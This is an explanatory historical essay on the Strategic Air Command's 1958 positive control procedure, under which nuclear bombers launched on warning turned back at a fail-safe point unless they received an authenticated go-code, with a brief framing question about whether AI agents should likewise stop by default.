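# Positive control of nuclear bombers, and whether AI agents should also stop by default

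## Why the United States wanted to launch bombers before it was sure of an attack

Positive control was a procedure that let the United States send nuclear bombers towards the Soviet Union before anyone had decided to attack it. The Strategic Air Command (SAC), the part of the US Air Force that ran the long-range bombers, adopted it in 1958. Crews flew to a set point outside enemy territory and turned back unless they received a coded order to continue. SAC's commanders wanted the procedure because they expected any warning of a Soviet attack to be short and uncertain. Critics replied that such launches might provoke a war, or that the order to continue might never arrive. People who build artificial intelligence (AI) systems now face a similar question about whether a program working on its own should continue or stop when it receives no further instruction.

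### The Strategic Air Command and its ground alert

SAC was created in 1946. It had its headquarters near Omaha, Nebraska, and its commander answered directly to the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the senior officers of the armed services. The force was powerful but slow at first. Wainstein, Cremeans and colleagues (1975), in *The Evolution of U.S. Strategic Command and Control and Warning, 1945-1972*, record that in the late 1940s SAC planned on taking 45 days to go to war. Its bombers could not reach the most distant Soviet targets and return to the United States without refuelling, so SAC first had to move aircraft, crews and supplies to overseas bases, in Britain and later in countries such as Morocco and Japan. Better in-flight refuelling let bombers leave for their targets from home under a war plan that took effect in 1955, and by the start of the 1960s the time SAC needed to go to war had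 fallen to 15 minutes.

The United States was in a hurry to launch because Soviet forces had grown. For ten years, Strategic Air Command (SAC) had worked from bases that no enemy could easily reach. *Peace . . . . is our Profession* (1991), SAC's own history of its alert force, dates the end of that safety to the mid-1950s, when the Soviet Union acquired thermonuclear weapons and built up its long-range bombers. SAC's planners assumed that the weaker side would try to make up the difference by surprise, and that its obvious target would be the parked American bombers.

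General Curtis LeMay, who commanded SAC until June 1957, had his staff work out a remedy called the ground alert. Bombers and their refuelling tankers would stand loaded with weapons and fuel, with crews close by and ready to take off at once. The planners aimed to keep one third of the aircraft on alert at all times, a figure they reached after weighing the demands of training, manpower and supply. In a first trial, from November 1956 to March 1957, two bomber wings kept a third of their aircraft on alert around the clock, and SAC concluded from this that the scheme was feasible.

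LeMay's successor, General Thomas Power, started the alert on 1 October 1957, before many of the details were settled. SAC then owned 1,528 bombers and 766 tankers, and it put 11 per cent of them, or roughly 250 aircraft, on alert that year. The share rose to 12 per cent in 1958, 20 per cent in 1959, one third in 1960 and, after President Kennedy raised the target, one half in July 1961. When positive control began, nearly nine in ten of SAC's aircraft were still outside the alert force.

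### What a surprise attack could do to parked bombers

The best-known calculations of the danger came from RAND, a research organisation under contract to the Air Force. RAND's *Protecting U.S. Power to Strike Back in the 1950's and 1960's* (1956) argues that deterring the Soviet Union depended on how many American bombers could still strike after a Soviet attack, and that this number could be close to zero however large the force had been before. It therefore rejects the usual way of comparing the two air forces, which was to count the bombers on each side. A one-megaton bomb would wreck unprotected bombers more than four nautical miles away.

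In one attack that RAND modelled, set in 1956, a first wave of 148 Soviet bombers enters the United States at night, flying at a little over 1,000 feet along routes with thin radar cover. Their 35 targets hold SAC's essential equipment and most of the country's bombs. RAND assigned three to eight bombers to each target, depending on how well defended it was. Some bombers turn back with faults, get lost or are shot down, and some bombs fail, but 102 bombs explode over their targets. That is almost three per target, when a single bomb could destroy 65 parked aircraft. The United States loses 95 per cent of its aircraft, and the few that survive have no bombs and are not ready for combat. RAND estimated that this wave would use only a fifth of the Soviet long-range force.

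The main reason for the result was lack of time. On these routes, an average of about 30 minutes passed between the first radar contact and the first bombs, and many bases had practically no warning, but most of SAC's bombers needed many hours to get ready. RAND also tested a scenario in which someone, by luck, spotted the attackers four hours early. In that scenario, most of the American aircraft got off the ground, but at most 12 per cent of them were ready to fight, and a second Soviet wave bombed the airfields where the rest would have had to land and prepare.

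Warning was of little use to a force that could not act on it quickly. RAND estimated how much reaction time mattered in a hypothetical 1961 attack by 300 bombers flying around the Arctic radars. With a third of Strategic Air Command on one hour's notice, at most 15 per cent of the force would survive ready for combat. With that third on 15 minutes' notice, almost all of it would escape, but nearly all the rest of the force would be lost.

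These attacks were exercises on maps, and the people who designed them were also arguing for some fifty changes to American defences. RAND said that it had assumed Soviet capabilities no greater than intelligence estimates allowed, and usually smaller, while being generous about American performance. It also said that it did not think an attack was imminent. The 95 per cent is an estimate of what a carefully planned raid could achieve if it went roughly to plan, and does not measure whether Soviet leaders would have dared to try. RAND worried that if the bombers were numerous but easy to destroy on the ground, the Soviet Union could win only by striking first, which would give it a reason to strike.

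### Why the warning would be ambiguous

Intelligence about Soviet preparations might warn of an attack, but RAND thought it too uncertain to rely on. It wrote that "Perhaps" was the most positive answer anyone could hope for when asking whether the Soviets were about to attack. RAND reasoned that a government can call off an attack until it has irrevocably committed its forces, and that the same preparations might mean Soviet commanders were expecting an American attack.

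Radar detected bombers well in tests, but it also produced many false alarms. In August 1957 the Air Force took over the main part of the Distant Early Warning Line, a chain of radar stations across the far north of the continent. The following summer SAC flew bombers and tankers through it on 73 test flights. The search radars detected every flight, and the command centres to the south received reports of 71. However, Wainstein and colleagues report that the automatic alarm on the main search radar went off some 9,750 times during the test, and that most of these alarms were false. A second type of radar, meant to detect low-flying aircraft, at times produced four false alarms a minute, and its operators lost confidence in it. The suspected causes included clouds, ice and electronic interference.

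The Soviet Union could also add to the confusion on purpose. RAND pointed out that Soviet aircraft on ordinary training and weather flights could keep crossing the parts of the radar line that ran over the sea, until crossings no longer suggested an attack. A real attack, meanwhile, might give very little warning. In another of RAND's 1956 cases, 56 bombers set out, nearly all of them flying alone by the time they approached the United States. Only one unidentified aircraft would have shown up early enough to count as a warning, and RAND thought it most unlikely that anyone would order an alert because of it. The raid would have damaged or destroyed 86 per cent of SAC's bombers.

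Missiles shortened the warning time further. The Air Force built separate radars to detect them, the Ballistic Missile Early Warning System (BMEWS), to give commanders a few minutes to decide what to do. According to the Air Defense Command's *History of BMEWS, 1957-1964*, the system was to alert SAC at least 15 minutes before impact. SAC hoped to spend no more than a minute and a half of that time passing the alarm to its bases. The first station, at Thule in Greenland, began operating on 30 September 1960. Five days later it picked up radar echoes from the moon and registered them as a possible missile threat. The system had predicted no points of impact, and both SAC and the joint US-Canadian air defence command correctly treated the alarm as false.

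### The dilemma

If SAC waited until it was certain of an attack, it might lose its bombers on their runways. But if it sent them to their targets on a false alarm, the United States would have started a nuclear war by mistake. RAND called the decision to send bombers on a strike "the decision to wage World War III." Better radar would reduce both risks. With any given radar, though, a rule that made SAC respond faster to real attacks would also make it respond to more false alarms.

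RAND examined several ways to make the bombers less dependent on warning. Spreading them over more bases would force the Soviet Union to send more aircraft, which would be easier to notice. But RAND judged that even 330 bases would not be enough, since the Soviet Union could add bombs faster than the United States could add bases. Shelters would help against the inaccurate missiles of the day but much less against bombers, which could aim well. SAC experimented with keeping some armed bombers in the air at all times, but in one 1959 trial it needed ten tankers to support five B-52s, its largest bombers. Most of the force still had to take off before the bombs fell to survive.

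RAND's solution was to treat the response as a series of decisions. SAC could call crews to their aircraft, or even have them take off, on weak evidence and fairly often, because it could undo those steps without losing much. It should demand much stronger evidence before doing anything final. RAND accepted that SAC would have to respond to some false alarms, since a force that ignored them all could not be relied on to move when a real attack came. This approach suited bombers but not long-range missiles, because a bomber could take off and later come back, whereas RAND classed firing a missile as a final decision.

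By the autumn of 1957 SAC held much the same view. Wainstein and colleagues describe a growing recognition that the bombers might have to take off before anyone had ordered a strike, because there would be little warning and it took a long time to reach a decision and transmit it. The rule that crews should turn back unless ordered to continue was meant to make such a launch safe. The RAND strategist Albert Wohlstetter later defended this rule.

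### Stop by default and continue by default

Before a bomber takes off, someone has to decide what the crew should do if they hear nothing more. Under a *stop by default* rule, the crew stops unless they receive a valid message to continue. A teenager is under the same kind of rule when their parents say "be home by ten unless we ring to say you can stay". If the teenager's phone is flat, they go home, even though their parents might have let them stay.

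Under a *continue by default* rule, an action continues unless a valid message stops it. Most subscriptions work this way. The company charges the customer's card every month until the customer cancels, and if the cancellation gets lost, the charges continue. Similarly, a bomber force that flew to its targets unless recalled would keep going if the recall order were lost. RAND warned in 1956 that without a rule for automatic return, the decision to launch "comes close to being a final decision."

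### Two meanings of "positive control"

SAC used *positive control* to mean its stop-by-default rule, under which a launched bomber could go past the set point only on a specific order. Later writing on nuclear weapons often uses the term differently. Hayes (2026), in *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01*, takes it to mean the assurance that commanders can always use their nuclear weapons. This sense is usually paired with *negative control*, the assurance that nobody can use the weapons without authority. *Nuclear Surety*, a chapter of a Department of Defense handbook, lists positive control alongside safety and security, and sums up all three in the requirement that a weapon must always detonate on its target when the president authorises it and never otherwise.

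The difference matters most when communications fail. If the president orders an attack but one crew turns back at the set point because its radio is dead, positive control has worked as intended in SAC's sense but failed in the later sense, because a weapon that the president wanted to use was not used. Hayes analyses an instruction from the US Strategic Command, which took over SAC's nuclear role. The instruction requires the armed services to estimate how likely crews are to receive a valid order and carry it out in time, and the crew with the dead radio would count against that estimate. SAC's meaning is the relevant one for the bombers of the 1950s and 1960s.

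### The question for AI agents

An *AI agent* is an AI model that pursues a task by taking actions through software tools, often over many steps. An agent *delegates* when it gives part of its task and authority to another agent, called a *sub-agent*. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) distinguishes delegation from merely splitting a job into pieces because delegation also assigns responsibility and the power to act. The chain usually starts with a person, who may be several steps away from the agent that finally sends the payment or deletes the file. If that agent hears nothing more from anyone earlier in the chain, should it continue until someone tells it to stop, or should its authority expire unless someone renews it?

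## How crews were made to turn back unless ordered on

Under SAC's turn-back rule, bomber crews had to turn back at a set place on each route, called the *fail-safe point*, unless they received a coded radio message, called the *go-code*, ordering them to continue.

### Who gave the order, and when

In October 1957, three weeks after starting the ground alert, General Power wrote from Strategic Air Command headquarters to General Thomas White, the Air Force chief of staff. Power had 129 bombers on alert, carrying 138 nuclear weapons, and the first of the bombers overseas could be in the air within half an hour. He complained that this speed was of little use if he had to wait two hours for a decision to use the weapons, or even to launch the aircraft "on a recall basis". He had no authority to use a nuclear weapon under any circumstances. He also feared that if he gambled and sent the bombers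 towards their targets just to get them off the ground, he might end up worse off than if he had kept them at home.

On 1 March 1958, White gave Power authority to launch the alert force, but not to attack. Power was to launch it automatically in a "defense emergency", under the turn-back rule. White then informed the Joint Chiefs of Staff in a two-page memorandum, CSAFM-72-58 (State Department, *Memorandum From Chief of Staff, USAF, to the JCS*). He named three weaknesses in the existing arrangements: early warning was poor, the government had no quick way to reach a decision, and nobody had authority to launch the alert force. His remedy would put bombers in the air "without the slightest risk should the alert prove to be false." Like RAND, he ruled out treating missiles the same way.

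The State Department dates the memorandum to 10 March 1958, nine days after the order. One online transcription of the U.S. Air Force text dates it to 1956, but that cannot be right because White mentions his March 1958 order in the memorandum.

President Eisenhower's part in this is less clear. Burr (2001), in *Launch on Warning*, writes that Eisenhower approved SAC's proposals for the procedure in 1958. White had ordered it in March of that year, and the president accepted it about three months later. Eisenhower asked about the procedure on 3 April at a meeting of the National Security Council, which advised him on defence and foreign policy. Donald Quarles, the deputy secretary of defense, reported back in late May, and the president agreed with his answers, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 367th Meeting of the National Security Council*. The formal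 action that Eisenhower approved on 1 June notes only that the Council had heard and discussed the report. By 9 July officials could describe the procedure to him as "previously approved", in the *Briefing for the President on SAC Operations with Sealed-Pit Weapons* (1958).

The procedure's name changed that spring. White had called it "Fail Safe", and Christian Herter of the State Department still used that name on 21 April, in the department's *Memorandum of Conversation Between Eisenhower and Herter*. At the late May meeting, General Robert Cutler, Eisenhower's assistant for national security, introduced it as "now christened" Positive Control. The public kept using the old name much longer, partly because of the 1962 novel *Fail-Safe*, in which SAC accidentally sends its bombers an attack order.

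### From the alarm to the fail-safe point

Time magazine's 1958 article *The Safety Catch On the Deterrent* describes the procedure step by step. The article defends SAC against Soviet accusations, and much of its detail probably came from the Air Force, so it is better evidence of how SAC meant the procedure to work than of how reliably it worked.

SAC had worked out a route for each bomber under its emergency war plans. Crews were first briefed on where along that route they would have to turn back, which varied by mission.

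An alert began when radar detected aircraft that nobody could identify. Power or a deputy, in the underground command post near Omaha, chose one of scores of war plans and sent the order to some or all of about 70 bases. Inside the United States, according to Wainstein and colleagues, a controller picked up a special handset and dialled a number that took over every line to the bases at once, and the controller's voice came out of a loudspeaker in each control room. In mid-1958 daily tests of this "Red Telephone" alerting system were still turning up a high proportion of malfunctions, and SAC won approval for a new one.

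From July 1960 SAC also kept a command post aircraft ready to take off, with a general in charge of its team. The general could launch the alert force under positive control, but normally needed instructions from a higher headquarters to pass on the go-code.

When a klaxon sounded at the bases, the crews ran to their aircraft. In October 1957 Power had given two hours as the time for the last alert aircraft in the United States to take off. A few months later, Time magazine reported that SAC could get loaded bombers into the air within seven minutes of the klaxon, including two minutes of taxiing to the runway. SAC was also designing a slip-on shoe so that crews would not lose seconds tying their laces.

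Crews in 1958 set off without knowing whether the launch was a test or real. This made the drills more realistic, and it meant that crews could not treat a launch as proof that war had begun. *The SAC Mentality* (Deaile, 2007) describes a somewhat different routine from the years when SAC also had missiles. While the pilots started the engines, the navigators decoded a message to learn whether they were going to war or on another exercise.

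By 1961 the first wave of bombers had to fly for about six hours to reach their fail-safe points, and SAC expected to use this time to find out whether the alarm was real. Time thought it overwhelmingly likely that SAC would have recalled the bombers well before they reached those points. An ordinary false alarm would therefore end with a message telling the crews to come home. The rule that crews should turn back if they heard nothing covered cases in which that message failed to arrive or nobody in Washington had yet decided what to do. Crews could not arm their weapons before the fail-safe point.

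According to Time, no SAC bomber had ever reached its fail-safe point in an emergency launch caused by unidentified radar echoes, so in the spring of 1958 the case for the rule rested on exercises. SAC wanted more of them, and the officials who briefed Eisenhower that July proposed launching each unit's alert force once a year without notice, on its real war routes and with real bombs aboard. The aircraft would return at or before the fail-safe point. The officials expected this to take about 190 flights in the first year. Only units that were too slow would have to repeat the exercise.

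### Silence or the go-code

According to the Council's minutes, most bombers launched from the ground had to turn home promptly if they reached the fail-safe point without receiving orders. Eisenhower had suggested in April that crews might wait in a set area for a time, so that a late order could still reach them. The Joint Chiefs liked the idea but found that most of the aircraft could not do it, because the war plans already used each bomber's full range to cover all the targets, leaving only minimum fuel at the end. Quarles told the Council that only a small percentage of the force could circle unless the winds were extremely favourable. In Burr's 2001 account, by contrast, the bombers circle near the point until they receive orders either to attack or to go home.

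The go-code had to reach a bomber on its way out, because a bomber that had turned back an hour earlier might not have enough fuel left to reach its target.

SAC headquarters sent the code through the Air Force's worldwide communications network to ground radio stations along the bombers' routes, and the stations passed it to each aircraft as it made contact. Power had little faith in the existing radios. In October 1957 he told General LeMay, by then the Air Force's vice chief of staff, that redirecting the bombers after launch would be "next to impossible". Wainstein and colleagues think he was probably exaggerating. Power wanted the Air Force to buy *single side band* radio, which concentrates a transmitter's power in half of the usual signal and so carries a voice further. Because the equipment would cost millions of dollars, SAC first tried the procedure with the radios it had.

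The trial, code-named NOAHS ARK, ran from 15 November 1957 to 15 January 1958. SAC grouped the alert force's outbound flight paths into 12 general routes. Crews flew these routes and called selected ground stations, trying to receive the go-code before they reached the fail-safe point. After each mission, the crew reported to headquarters which message they had received. SAC had planned for each of its three air forces to fly every route at least six times, for a total of at least 216 missions. It flew 65, of which 50 succeeded. SAC blamed most of the failures on poorly briefed crews and shortcomings in the supporting ground facilities.

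White gave the Joint Chiefs a higher figure. He wrote that over the previous few months the Air Force had got the "go" word through to 95 per cent of the aircraft tested, and that he expected better equipment and procedures to bring this close to 100 per cent. Fifty missions out of 65 is only 77 per cent. White may have included other flights, or counted differently, since a mission could consist of several aircraft. Suppose SAC called a mission successful only if every aircraft in it received the code. A mission of five aircraft, each with an independent 95 per cent chance of receiving it, would then succeed about 77 per cent of the time (0.95⁵). The two figures could therefore describe the same performance, though neither White nor Wainstein and colleagues explain how SAC counted.

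Both figures come from peacetime flights by crews who had orders to call the stations and ask, so they are weak evidence of what would have happened after nuclear explosions had disrupted the radio or destroyed the transmitters. They also cover only half of the procedure. White gave no test result for crews turning back, and wrote only that the concept ensured that the entire force would do so.

SAC got its new radios, and by March 1960 it had four single side band stations for talking to aircraft.

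### Checking the order, and cancelling it

A crew that heard a go-code had to authenticate it before obeying. *Authentication* means checking that a message comes from someone entitled to send it and that nobody has forged, altered or replayed it. Time gave "Implement Plan Red Fox Eight" as an example of an order to proceed. The crew had to check such an order with their base command and make several cross-checks on the message and the radio frequency, in case an enemy was trying to trick them. Then they had to receive a further order confirming the first. Each check made a false order less likely to succeed, but the confirmation was one more message that had to get through.

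Normally only the president could give the final order to attack, which Power would relay to his units. If the president was unable to act, Time reported, a group of senior officials in Washington could give the order. The magazine did not mention the Eisenhower administration's secret programme for giving some commanders that authority in advance.

Time also stressed that the United States could cancel the order at any moment until the bombs fell. But a crew that had accepted the go-code and flown past the fail-safe point would bomb their target if they heard nothing more. The procedure made crews stop by default only up to that point. After it, a president who changed his mind would have depended on the radio reaching every aircraft. If a recall had missed the same share of bombers as the "go" word did in White's tests, one crew in twenty would have bombed the Soviet Union after the president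 had called off the attack.

### Bombers that were already in the air

SAC adapted the procedure for the airborne alert, its practice of keeping some armed bombers in the air at all times. It first tried this at length in Head Start, an exercise at Loring Air Force Base in Maine from 15 September to 15 December 1958.

Under the plan Eisenhower's briefers had shown him in July, a B-52 would take off every six hours and stay up for 20 hours. For about 18 of those hours, it would have enough fuel to reach a Soviet target. Three bombers, each carrying two bombs, would always be able to attack, and sometimes a fourth would be flying home with too little fuel to do so. Eisenhower did not let the aircraft carry nuclear weapons until mid-October, a month into the exercise.

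During these long flights, SAC headquarters kept sending the crews coded radio messages called Foxtrot messages. According to Burr (2010), who published the Air Force's film about the exercise, routine messages were frequent and labeled "no answer required", while a message marked "no test" would commit the crew to combat.

Crews that kept hearing the routine messages knew that their receivers were working and that headquarters was still on the air, which they could not have known if they had been waiting in silence for a single go-code. But because crews did not have to reply, headquarters could not tell from these messages alone which aircraft had heard them.

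A bomber on airborne alert that received no attack order stayed on its circuit until its time was up, rather than turning for home early, and then another aircraft took its place. Burr's description of bombers circling as they wait for orders fits these flights much better than it fits bombers launched from the ground in an emergency. In both cases, a crew that received no order stayed away from the target.

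By the early 1960s SAC was keeping 12 B-52s in the air around the clock. Time's *SAC's Deadly Daily Dozen* reports that two crewmen as well as the pilot had to authenticate the coded signals from the command post before a bomber could head for its target. A B-52 crewman quoted in Aero-Web's *What Was Airborne Alert Like?* remembered a wooden footlocker on the lower deck that held the folders for the war mission. It had two combination padlocks, and the crew were to open it only if they received an authentic go-code.

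### What made a crew turn back

Time compared the fail-safe idea to the dead man's throttle on a train, a pedal or lever that the driver has to keep pressing. If the driver collapses and lets go, the train stops. The comparison describes SAC's intention well but is misleading about the mechanism. A machine applies the train's brakes, but no device turned a bomber round at the fail-safe point, and a crew that did nothing would keep flying the same way. When Time and later historians wrote that the aircraft would return "automatically", they were describing a rule for the crew to follow.

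The bombers carried devices to stop a weapon from going off by accident. In the July 1958 briefing's example, a B-47, someone had to pull out a pin by hand to unlock the bomb rack before a bomb could leave the aircraft. In peacetime SAC kept this pin locked and sealed. Once the pin was out, the crew then had to work either a sealed emergency handle or the bomb release switches. The bomb also had its own safety switch, which someone checked by eye before take-off. These safeguards made it very unlikely that a single mistake or fault would cause a nuclear explosion. But the crew would carry out the release steps themselves in wartime, so the safeguards could not stop a crew acting deliberately.

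Older bombs were not ready for use until someone inserted their nuclear components. Newer "sealed-pit" bombs removed this step because the components were built in, so they were ready for use at takeoff. Head Start was the first exercise with powerful bombs of this type.

Rules requiring crew members to check each other made it harder for one person to act alone. On the airborne alert, regulations required anyone arming a bomb to have another crew member standing by and watching closely. Arming the bombs also meant turning knobs, breaking seals and inserting keys. A pilot who had lost his mind would have needed others on board to help him, or at least not to stop him. The rules offered much less protection if the whole crew agreed to attack, or if they all believed a false order was real.

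No electronic interlock prevented a B-52's crew from arming and dropping its weapons, according to Don Clawson, who flew the bombers. In his memoir *Is There Something the Crew Should Know?* (2003), which Burr quotes, Clawson wrote that "there was no such system", although films such as *Dr. Strangelove* had given people the idea that there was. Looking back, he was amazed at the "total reliance" on the integrity of the crews. This is one pilot's recollection, published decades later, but it fits what the Air Force did and did not claim at the time. In 1963 and 1964 the Air Force made a film, *SAC Command Post*, to reassure the public that nobody could start a nuclear war without authority. The film shows crews who have to act together and authenticate their orders, but Burr notes that it leaves out how far a bomber crew could use its weapons on its own decision.

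SAC therefore had to produce crews who would follow the rule. According to the 1958 briefing, a crew could not become combat-ready until it had shown repeatedly, on the ground and in the air, that it could handle the new weapons. It then had to complete at least 20 hours of realistic ground training on them every four months. SAC immediately put any crew that fell below its standards on probation. Deaile, in his history of SAC's culture, finds that the command demanded standard procedures and did not tolerate mistakes, above all with nuclear weapons. An unofficial SAC slogan was "To err is human; to forgive is not SAC policy," according to *SAC's Half Century* in Air & Space Forces Magazine.

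This discipline suited positive control fairly well, since the turn-back was one more procedure for crews to learn and repeat. But crews could follow a procedure only if they had been taught it properly. In NOAHS ARK, poor briefing was one of the two main reasons missions failed, even though these were planned test flights and the aircraft were not under fire. Those failures involved receiving the go-code, but the instruction to turn back reached crews through the same kind of briefing.

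A more secure method, the *permissive action link*, was available from the early 1960s. It is a lock that prevents anyone from arming a nuclear weapon without the right code. The Kennedy administration had these locks put on American nuclear weapons in Europe. Military leaders, including Power, resisted the idea. The Joint Chiefs argued that no single device could make weapons both safer and more ready for use, and they worried more about readiness. SAC's bombers had no coded controls until well over a decade after positive control began. The Air Force had installed them on its bombers and strategic missiles by 1976 or 1977, after officials had begun to take seriously the danger that their own personnel might misuse the weapons.

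One version of the lock for bombs used a control unit in the cockpit and a four-digit code. An order to attack can include the code, and a crew that never receives it cannot arm the bomb, even if they fly past the fail-safe point.

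## The case for making return the default

Defenders of the turn-back rule argued that it let SAC launch its bombers early and also made radio failures less dangerous. If an attack order failed to get through, the bomber would turn back, which they thought far better than a bomber attacking because it had missed a recall order. General White made the strongest claim, promising a launch "without the slightest risk" if the alarm was false.

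### Deciding to launch before deciding to attack

RAND had recommended the same rule in September 1956, eighteen months before White ordered it. White credited the Air Force with developing the idea, and RAND did not claim to have invented it.

RAND wanted to speed up the chain of decisions that got SAC's bombers ready to leave. In 1956 SAC's commander waited for the Continental Air Defense Command to declare an alert before he decided whether to prepare them. Those alerts cost the civilian economy so much that air defence commanders could declare them only on clear evidence of an attack. RAND thought a sensibly planned attack was unlikely to provide such evidence before the bombs fell. SAC's own preparations were cheaper, so it could start them without waiting for an alert.

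RAND suggested judging the evidence for each step with a statistical method from factory quality control, in which inspectors test items one at a time until the results are clear enough to accept or reject the batch. SAC would add up radar reports in a similar way and take each step when the evidence passed a set level.

The more harm a mistake would do, the stronger the evidence must be. Suppose that losing a bomber on the ground in a real attack counts as 1 unit of harm, and that a needless flight counts as 0.01 units, for fuel, wear and the risk of a crash. Launching the bomber then does less harm on average than waiting if the chance of a real attack is above about 1 per cent. But suppose that sending the bomber to its target by mistake would do 100 units of harm. If nobody could take back the order to attack, the chance of a real attack would have to be above about 99 per cent to justify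 giving it. These values are invented, and different ones would move both thresholds. But as long as a mistaken attack is much worse than a wasted flight, a wide range of warnings would justify launching but not attacking. The turn-back rule let SAC launch bombers on those warnings without committing them to an attack.

### Why missiles had to wait

Albert Wohlstetter, who had led the RAND study, made the case in public two years later in *The Delicate Balance of Terror* (Wohlstetter, 1958). He argued that deciding to fire a nuclear missile is much harder than deciding "simply to start a manned aircraft on its way" with orders to return unless told to continue. Any method of recalling or diverting a missile in flight might break down. A government would therefore want clearer evidence before firing, would take longer to decide, and might never fire.

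Wohlstetter was criticising a plan to base two new American missiles, Thor and Jupiter, in Europe. People hoped these missiles would respond at the push of a button. He replied that the time needed to decide also counted, and that deciding would take longer if several governments had to agree on what an unclear warning meant. The early missiles also used liquid oxygen, which crews could not keep in the tanks for long, so in this respect they would be less ready than bombers on alert.

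White had ruled out launching missiles on warning for a similar reason. In his memorandum, which the State Department later published, he wrote that he expected missile-warning radars to pick up false targets, so at first nobody could be sure whether an attack was real.

In *U. S. Policy on Continental Defense* (July 1960), the National Security Council's Planning Board, which drafted policy papers for the Council, called bombers "recallable" and missiles "irrecallable". "Recallable" is a loose word, since it would also cover a bomber with orders to attack unless recalled. The board expected the new missile-warning radars to give 15 minutes' notice. That was long enough to get the alert bombers into the air, but too short for the government to decide on an attack and order it before the Soviet missiles landed. Officials could make that decision while the bombers were in flight, provided that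 they and their communications survived.

The board thought it "questionable" that American doctrine would allow anyone to fire missiles on warning alone. It wanted a reliable bomb alarm, a network of sensors that would report nuclear explosions near the bases, so that leaders would know whether Soviet missiles had hit.

Later false alarms showed why the bombers' hours of flight mattered. Burr describes one that he dates to 1980. Someone phoned Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, in the middle of the night to say that warning systems were reporting an attack by 2,200 Soviet missiles. Brzezinski was about to call Carter, who would have had three to seven minutes to decide how to respond, when he learned that other systems showed no attack. Someone had put a tape of a military exercise into a warning computer. SAC could have launched bombers on that alarm and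 still had hours to find the mistake.

However, this advantage matters only for weapons that must leave quickly to survive. The Planning Board listed several ways for missiles to survive an attack without launching, such as spreading them out, moving them around or putting them in hardened sites. A missile that is likely to survive does not need to launch on an uncertain warning. SAC had no programme to harden its bombers' bases, so the bombers still had to leave.

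### Two ways for a message to go missing

Time traced the name "fail safe" to the engineering principle that any dangerous machine that can fail will fail, and so should be designed to do little or no harm when it does. Stopping a train is usually harmless, but turning a bomber round in a real war is not, so the defenders of positive control had to show that wrongly turning back would do less harm than wrongly attacking.

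Wohlstetter compared the two possible instructions to the crews. Suppose that SAC launches 100 bombers and that its radio messages reach 95 per cent of them, the rate White gave for the "go" word. If the attack is real, the president orders the bombers on, and if the alarm is false, SAC wants them all back.

| Rule for the crews | The attack is real | The alarm is false |
|---|---|---|
| Stop by default | 5 bombers wrongly turn back | All 100 return |
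| Continue by default | All 100 go on | 5 bombers wrongly go on |

If bombers stop by default, the force loses a twentieth of its strength in a real war, a kind of loss Wohlstetter called "only a small percentage diminution". If they continue by default, five crews who have not heard the recall fly on to bomb a country that has not attacked. He thought this was perhaps the worst of all the poor ways to start a war.

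If each of 100 crews has a separate 5 per cent chance of missing the recall, an average of five bombers would fly on after a false alarm. That average understates the danger, because one bomber might be enough to start the war. The chance that all 100 crews hear the recall is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6 per cent, so at least one bomber would continue towards its target after almost every false alarm.

Better radios would reduce this danger but not remove it. If the recall reached 99.9 per cent of crews, there would still be about a 10 per cent chance that at least one of the 100 missed it. Over ten false alarms, the chance would rise to 63 per cent. Wohlstetter made the same argument without figures, writing that with hundreds of aircraft and repeated false alarms the probability of accidental war "would rapidly approach certainty". SAC could have repeated the recall for hours, which would have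 helped crews who were briefly out of range but not those with a broken receiver.

Keeping the bombers on the ground until the evidence was clear would also have avoided this danger, but Wohlstetter thought it would make a Soviet attack more likely. He saw this as a general problem with deterrence. Keeping forces ready and spread out discouraged a deliberate attack but raised the risk of an accidental war. He wanted planners to reduce the risk of accidents wherever they could without making the force correspondingly more vulnerable, and he considered the turn-back rule a good example of this.

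### Comparing the expected losses

We can write the comparison as a formula. Let *q* be the chance that the attack is real, and let *m* be the share of messages that crews miss. Let *S* be the loss if one bomber wrongly stops, and *G* the loss if one wrongly goes on. The *expected loss* from an error is the loss it would cause multiplied by its probability.

Under stop by default, a bomber errs when the attack is real and its crew misses the go-code, so the expected loss per bomber is *qmS*. Under continue by default, it errs when the alarm is false and its crew misses the recall, so the expected loss is (1 − *q*)*mG*.

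Suppose one launch in ten responds to a real attack, crews miss 5 per cent of messages, *S* is 1 and *G* is 100. The expected loss per bomber is 0.1 × 0.05 × 1 = 0.005 under stop by default. Under continue by default, it is 0.9 × 0.05 × 100 = 4.5, which is 900 times as much.

Stop by default has the lower expected loss whenever *qS* is less than (1 − *q*)*G*, where *q* is the share of launches that respond to real attacks, *S* is the loss from a mistaken return, and *G* is the loss from a mistaken attack. The share of missed messages, *m*, cancels because it multiplies both sides. Improving the radio therefore makes both rules safer but does not change which is better, as long as crews are equally likely to miss a go-code and a recall. If half of launches responded to real attacks, stop by default would be better whenever a mistaken attack was worse than a mistaken return. If nine in ten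 did, a mistaken attack would have to be more than nine times as bad as a mistaken return.

With *G* at 100 and *S* at 1, continuing by default is the better rule only when the chance of a real attack is above about 99 per cent. The threshold is the same for an attack that can't be recalled, because in both cases the planner is deciding what the bomber should do if it receives no more information. If the evidence is too weak to justify an attack now, a crew that hears nothing more should not attack later. This is probably the strongest argument for the turn-back rule, since SAC wanted the rule for warnings too uncertain to justify an attack.

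A real war would probably make the go-code harder to receive than a recall in peacetime. Suppose crews missed half of all go-codes but still only 5 per cent of recalls. In the example, the expected loss under stop by default would rise to 0.05, still far below 4.5. A wrong return might also do less harm than it seems to, because the bomber would still exist. RAND wanted SAC to prepare spare airfields where bombers that had escaped an attack could land, refuel and then strike. A crew that had turned back by mistake might still be able to refuel and strike if it could find a usable runway.

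### What the formula leaves out

The formula assumes that crews never accept a *false order*, meaning one that is mistaken, forged or unauthorised. Under stop by default, the dangerous false order is a go-code. In the example, a one in 18,000 chance that a crew would accept a false go-code during a false alarm would add about as much expected loss as missing 5 per cent of genuine go-codes. It would therefore be worth losing some genuine orders to make false ones even slightly less likely. Under continue by default, the enemy could gain by forging a recall, which might send the whole force home during a war.

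A genuine order can also be a mistake. If a false alarm convinced the president that an attack was under way, the crews would receive an authenticated go-code, and the turn-back rule would not stop them. Wohlstetter accepted this, writing that the procedure could make such misjudgements somewhat less likely by giving governments longer to decide, but that it "by no means eliminates the possibility of accident". He also worried about people acting irrationally and equipment failing, and pointed to two accidents involving B-47 bombers in 1958, at Sidi Slimane in Morocco and at Florence, South Carolina. But General Nathan Twining, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, called the procedure foolproof, according to Time. Both his claim and White's "without the slightest risk" went well beyond what the argument could support.

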